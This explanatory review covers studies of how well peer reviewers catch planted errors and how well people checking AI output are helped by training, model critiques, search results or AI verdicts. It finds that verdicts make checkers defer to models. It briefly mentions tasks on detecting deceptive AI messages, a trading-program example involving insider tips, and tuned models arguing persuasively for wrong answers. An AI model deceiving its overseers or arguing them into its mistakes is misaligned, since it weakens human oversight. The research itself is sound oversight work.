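*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a further analysis of the same trial by type of error. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flawed method of assigning patients to treatments by chance. In each paper, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers.

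Going by these figures, about half of all reviewers noticed the biased randomisation in the first paper. The average reviewer found 2.58 major errors, so on average only about one in four found each of the other eight. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study, probably because judging context takes knowledge from outside the paper, whereas a reviewer can check randomisation against a textbook procedure.

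A small study of reviews published with 12 BMJ articles fits this pattern. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur found that reviewers dealt better with errors in how researchers conducted a study than with errors in the assumptions behind it. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* describes 260 readers who missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies within one clinical trial report.

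Training cannot have changed this pattern much. The package group's lead of one error is its total gain across the nine major errors, an average of about 11 percentage points per error. Unless trainees got worse at finding some errors, at most one or two could have gone from rarely caught to usually caught. The 2008 analysis describes the effect of training on error detection as slight.

Some experts object that counting errors underrates reviewers, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. Richard Smith, who edited the BMJ at the time of the trial, had described a similar experiment in which none of 300 reviewers found more than five of eight planted errors. Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter that she had been one of those reviewers. She had listed three fatal flaws, offered to look more closely if the journal wished, and heard nothing back.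 Smith responded in Times Higher Education that she had no evidence that many others had done the same.

Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to recommend rejection. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who did. Early stopping probably lowered the counts somewhat but does not explain why so many reviewers did not recommend rejecting a badly flawed paper.

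### Later trials and a checklist for novices

Later research has mostly added to the doubts about short courses. The 2016 meta-analysis pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the rated quality of reviews, though the results varied widely between trials. Cochrane's 2023 review covered ten trials and concluded that training may bring little or no improvement. Its estimate for error detection came only from the BMJ trial, so the later trials provide almost no evidence on whether trained reviewers found more mistakes.

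Most of the trials used editors' ratings instead of counts of planted errors, and the ratings are less reliable. In the BMJ trial, two people counting planted errors agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91), while two editors rating the quality of a review agreed less well (0.65). A course could also improve error detection without changing an editor's rating by much.

Longer, more personal training has not clearly worked better. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned senior mentors to some new reviewers at an emergency medicine journal for their first three reviews. The meta-analysis, which found no overall effect, includes a mentoring trial at that journal. Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues (2024), in *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training*, report more positive results,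 but they compared 55 mentees only with their own earlier performance.

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) report much larger differences for a narrower task. They recruited 119 students and junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. The novices learned to use an online checklist of information that a trial report must contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. They practised each item on extracts from published trials and received feedback with an explanation. They also learned to compare the main outcome in a manuscript with the one registered beforehand, because some researchers switch to one that gives a better result.

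Each novice then checked one manuscript with the checklist open. The researchers compared the results with reports on the same manuscripts by the journals' usual reviewers. Two experienced specialists supplied the correct answers. The d′ values below are estimates from the published rates.

| | Novices with training and checklist | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information: catch rate | 86% | 20% |
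| Missing information: false alarm rate | 39% | 23% |
| Missing information: d′ | 1.36 | −0.10 |
| Switched outcome: catch rate | 61% | 11% |
| Switched outcome: false alarm rate | 23% | 2% |
| Switched outcome: d′ | 1.02 | 0.83 |

The novices were far better at noticing missing information, though they raised more false alarms. The usual reviewers complained about complete items as often as about incomplete ones. But nobody had asked them to go through the list, so their silence on an item does not mean they judged it complete.

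The novices caught switched outcomes at more than five times the usual reviewers' rate, but their d′ was only slightly higher. Most of the difference came from the novices' greater readiness to report a switch. The usual reviewers' d′ is very rough, because their 2% false alarm rate is based on one or two cases.

Some of the novices' false alarms may also reflect a stricter definition of incompleteness. The checklist counted an item as incomplete if a single detail was missing, while the specialists were told to object only to gaps that would seriously hinder someone using the trial's results. The novices received both a lesson and a checklist, and neither was randomly assigned, so the study cannot isolate the lesson's effect.

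The checklist helps reviewers find omissions because they can check whether each required item is present. Omissions are hard to identify by marking spans of text. Trial reports have an agreed list of required items, but most chatbot answers do not.

### From manuscripts to AI answers

The main difficulty for both peer reviewers and people who check expert-level AI output is finding the flawed step in plausible prose. The BMJ reviewers had relevant knowledge and ample time but found only a quarter to a third of the major errors. A day's training is therefore unlikely to turn specialists into reliable checkers of AI reasoning.

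The comparison with AI answers is limited, however, because a paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to become suspicious, while an AI answer may contain only one error. An untrained reviewer with a 24% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, would miss all nine about 8% of the time but would miss a single error 76% of the time. At the package group's 35%, the reviewer would still miss a single error 65% of the time. Finding one error probably makes a reviewer look harder for others, so a lone error could be harder to catch than these figures suggest.

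The kinds of error also differ, because researchers usually plant mistakes that break a known rule. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a 2017 pilot trial with trainee neurologists, used manuscripts that each contained ten violations of published reporting guidelines. A course on those guidelines would therefore cover the errors themselves. Language models make some mistakes of this sort, but the BMJ course in appraising randomised trials would help little with an invented source or with an invalid step in a legal argument or a proof.

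Planted errors may also be easier to notice because the rest of the paper still describes the original, sound study. When a model argues for a wrong answer, its whole argument can be consistent with the mistake, as happened with the tuned models in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Trust in the author could affect the results in either direction. The BMJ reviewers did not know who had written the papers, but some worked out that the texts came from published articles. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised someone had tampered with them and searched harder. Chatbot users may likewise trust an answer because earlier ones were right.

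A reader's expectations about the conclusion affect how they judge a paper. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, gave the methods of the positive version higher scores, and were more likely to recommend it for publication. People checking AI output may likewise search less carefully when the answer is the one they hoped for, and neither BMJ course taught reviewers to guard against that.

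## Help at the moment of judgement compared with training

Trained BMJ reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors, and doctors in Pakistan followed faulty advice despite a 20-hour course on AI. Another approach is to help people while they are judging, for example by showing them search results, another model's criticisms or a short list of possible answers. These aids can also be wrong. If an aid helps on some items and misleads on others, average accuracy may barely change, so the useful experiments report results separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

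### Criticisms written by a model

In an early version of this idea, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When the writer of a summary had tried to mislead readers, people who saw critiques also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

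Assisted checkers took about as many flaws directly from the model as unaided checkers found in total, and added about half that number themselves. Some of the flaws they would otherwise have written down themselves were presumably already on the model's list.

A longer list of criticisms will catch more errors but may contain more false complaints. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) measured both for CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, which gave the researchers an answer key. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience of Python, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, but it also raised many more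 trivial objections and reported more bugs that did not exist.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but also contained more false or trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, theirs were no more comprehensive but contained fewer such complaints, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

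CriticGPT has its own threshold for reporting a problem, which the researchers could adjust. When it commented more, it found more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. Where it reported a problem, a human reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other 76%, the complaint was wrong or minor, or the reviewer did not see its point.

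Later work has not shown that critiques make a human checker better than the AI alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform the model alone. Debate, a related method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has helped mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not.

### Sources to read or a verdict to accept

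Checkers also need to be able to tell when the aid is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could. Eighty crowd workers each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. Some saw only the claim. The rest also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for opposite verdicts. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time.

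People judged claims correctly 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help.

Jain and colleagues studied the same problem at Google DeepMind. They used Google's Gemini model to build a program that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim in a sentence and gave a verdict. People recruited online then judged whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate, and could also do their own searches. Different groups saw different parts of the program's output. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the program had the lowest confidence, and its verdicts on these were right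 only 60.5% of the time.

In the table, the AI's verdict is the item to check. A catch is a correct judgement when the verdict was wrong, and a false alarm is an incorrect judgement when the verdict was right. People who never saw the verdict are scored the same way. The d′ values are estimates from the published rates.

| What people saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Si and colleagues* | | | |
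| Claim only | 49% | 39% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.74 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 43% | 13% | 0.95 |
| Explanations for both sides | 56% | 27% | 0.76 |
| *Jain and colleagues* | | | |
| No aid | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.18 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | about 45% | 14% | about 0.95 |

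Giving people sources improved their judgement in both experiments, mostly by reducing false alarms. Catch rates rose by only 2 to 5 points, which could easily be chance. The gain in d′ was larger for Si's workers than for Jain's participants, probably because Si's workers without passages had nothing to consult, while Jain's unaided participants could use the web.

Verdicts mainly made people more willing to agree with the AI. In Si's experiment, adding the verdict and explanation to the passages left d′ about the same and lowered the catch rate from 54% to 43%. That drop is uncertain because each group had only 16 people. Jain's larger experiment gives firmer evidence. People who saw the reasoning and verdict caught fewer errors, and the drop was highly significant (p < 0.001).

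Showing people two opposing explanations restored the catch rate in Si's experiment, but people then had to decide which side was right, and they did no better than people given the passages. In Jain's version, people did about as well as they would have with no help.

Jain's participants had read warnings that the program could be wrong, but those who saw its verdict still over-relied on it. Showing the program's confidence next to its verdict also led to over-reliance (p = 0.042), even though the confidence scores were fairly accurate. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but over-reliance on the reasoning and verdict persisted. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

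Search results also help people judge whole chatbot answers. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people in the United States to each rate the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were true, three contained a minor falsehood and three a major one. One group in the experiment saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run the search themselves, with a query already typed in.

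| Average accuracy rating | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

The gap in ratings between true answers and minor falsehoods grew from 0.32 to 0.62 when people were given search results, and to 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Ratings of true answers did not fall, so greater suspicion of all answers cannot explain the change. The ratings do not show what share of errors people caught.

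The help was still limited. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, yet people kept rating minor falsehoods above the middle of the scale. They also liked the chatbot less when they could check its answers, which gives companies a reason not to show such results. The questions were general ones that a search engine can answer. A search would probably help less in checking a long argument whose individual facts are all true.

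### When help makes people repeat the model's mistakes

The largest of these experiments used newer models and a wider range of tasks. For Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 416 people made 35,613 judgements of 3,957 items. They decided, for instance, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which statements about a culture were true. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers counted their most common answer. One condition had no AI help, and the other two used different methods:

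- In top-N assistance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its three likeliest answers with a short justification for each. The answers appeared in random order without confidence scores, because the researchers hoped that people would notice when a less favoured answer was better.
- In iterative subtask delegation, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. Where its answers mostly agreed, it filled one in, and the person could change it. The person answered the rest. Gemini then either split the unresolved questions further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

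The table shows the results on items that the same model got right or wrong when it worked alone. The false alarm rates and d′ values are estimates from other published figures.

| Without help → with help | Top-N (Claude) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Right where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Wrong where the model was right | about 24% → 16% | about 22% → 11% |
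| d′ | 0.38 → 0.16 | 0.41 → 0.45 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but with either method people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The results for subtask delegation are roughly consistent with people agreeing more readily with Gemini while remaining equally able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With top-N assistance, people not only agreed more readily with Claude but also seem to have become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The d′ values are only a rough guide because many items had more than two possible answers, and someone who rejected the model's mistake but then made a different one counts as having missed it.

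This difficulty does not arise in the robot tasks, because people could only carry out the instruction or refuse it. Without help, they refused 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. They refused 81.2% with top-N assistance and 84.9% with subtask delegation, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

Seeing alternative answers did not help much. On the deception task, when Claude's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one item, a trading program bought shares after insider tips and then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three unaided people agreed. All three people with top-N assistance called it deceptive, although their list included the correct answer. They were also less confident than the unaided people, so they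 seem to have deferred to Claude despite their doubts.

Splitting a question into parts can look like careful checking even when one model answers all the parts. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in the answers to 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them. Another task asked which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. For one pair, Gemini's answers all favoured the same reply, and all three assisted people chose it. The three unaided people chose the other reply, which the original user had preferred.

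Shi and colleagues do not treat these differences as effects of the assistance. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that participants were randomly assigned. Each method also used a different model, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the model. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting people. That may be why top-N assistance lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of such questions.

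Even so, deference to the model is the most likely explanation. A less able group would probably have done worse on all items, but the assisted groups did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right.

An earlier test found less harm. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried earlier versions of both methods with GPT-5-mini, on items where that model was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The reason it did not fall there may be that people seldom got these items right on their own.

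Subtask delegation helped Xu's participants with long reading passages (a gain of 25 points) but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini split the conversations into questions about their subject matter and left out the question of whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

### Independent evidence and borrowed opinions

A passage or quotation is useful because a checker can compare it with the claim without trusting the model's judgement. Jain's program copied its quotations word for word from web pages, and software verified the copying. The sources still have to be good, though. In Si's experiment, people were much less accurate when the passages lacked some of the evidence needed to settle a claim.

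A verdict, a confidence score or a list of likely answers comes from the model's judgement, so it tends to fail where the model fails. A second model is only partly independent of the first. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's correct answers was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and unaided people. Unaided people were slightly less accurate than Claude overall, but they were right on 12.7% of items where Claude was wrong. Assistance that leads people to agree with the model loses some of these correct answers.

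A critique is more useful when the checker can test it. A programmer can run the code to see whether an alleged bug is real, which is easier than finding the bug. A criticism of a legal argument or a diagnosis is harder to test, and if the checker can't test it, it is just another opinion to consider.

Changing how a chatbot writes gives readers no new evidence, but it can make errors easier to see. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, shorter replies helped learners notice logical fallacies, probably because the fallacies were surrounded by less text. Shorter replies did not lead learners to consult other resources more often, so they would be of little use against a factual error that the learner had no reason to question. The researchers also concluded that designers need to keep learners engaged when constant hedging leads them to stop relying on a chatbot.

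When people see advice may matter too. Shi and colleagues propose asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, which would at least record an independent opinion. They did not test this, but it fits the finding that even physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion about a skin condition when they saw it before forming a view.

### Aids for people with more practice

None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to training and others to an aid, so any comparison of the two is loose. Search results and quotations raised d′ by about 0.3 in Jain's experiment. Clark and colleagues' three annotated examples raised it by about 0.25, though the task was recognising machine-written text. A one-sentence warning raised it by about 0.2 for spotting falsehoods. A good aid therefore seems to help about as much as these short forms of training. However, an aid takes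 time at every judgement, and all of Jain's aids made people slower.

Jain and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they later returned to the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, a gain slightly larger than the 6 points that search results and quotations had added for less practised raters. Some of the gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out or from people seeing the same sentences again.

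The search results and quotations did not significantly improve the practised raters' accuracy. When they saw the program's full output, including its verdict and confidence, their accuracy on these sentences fell to 70.0% (p = 0.004). An organisation that trains its checkers should therefore test its aids again after the training, because a display that does no harm to beginners may make trained checkers less accurate than they would be without it.
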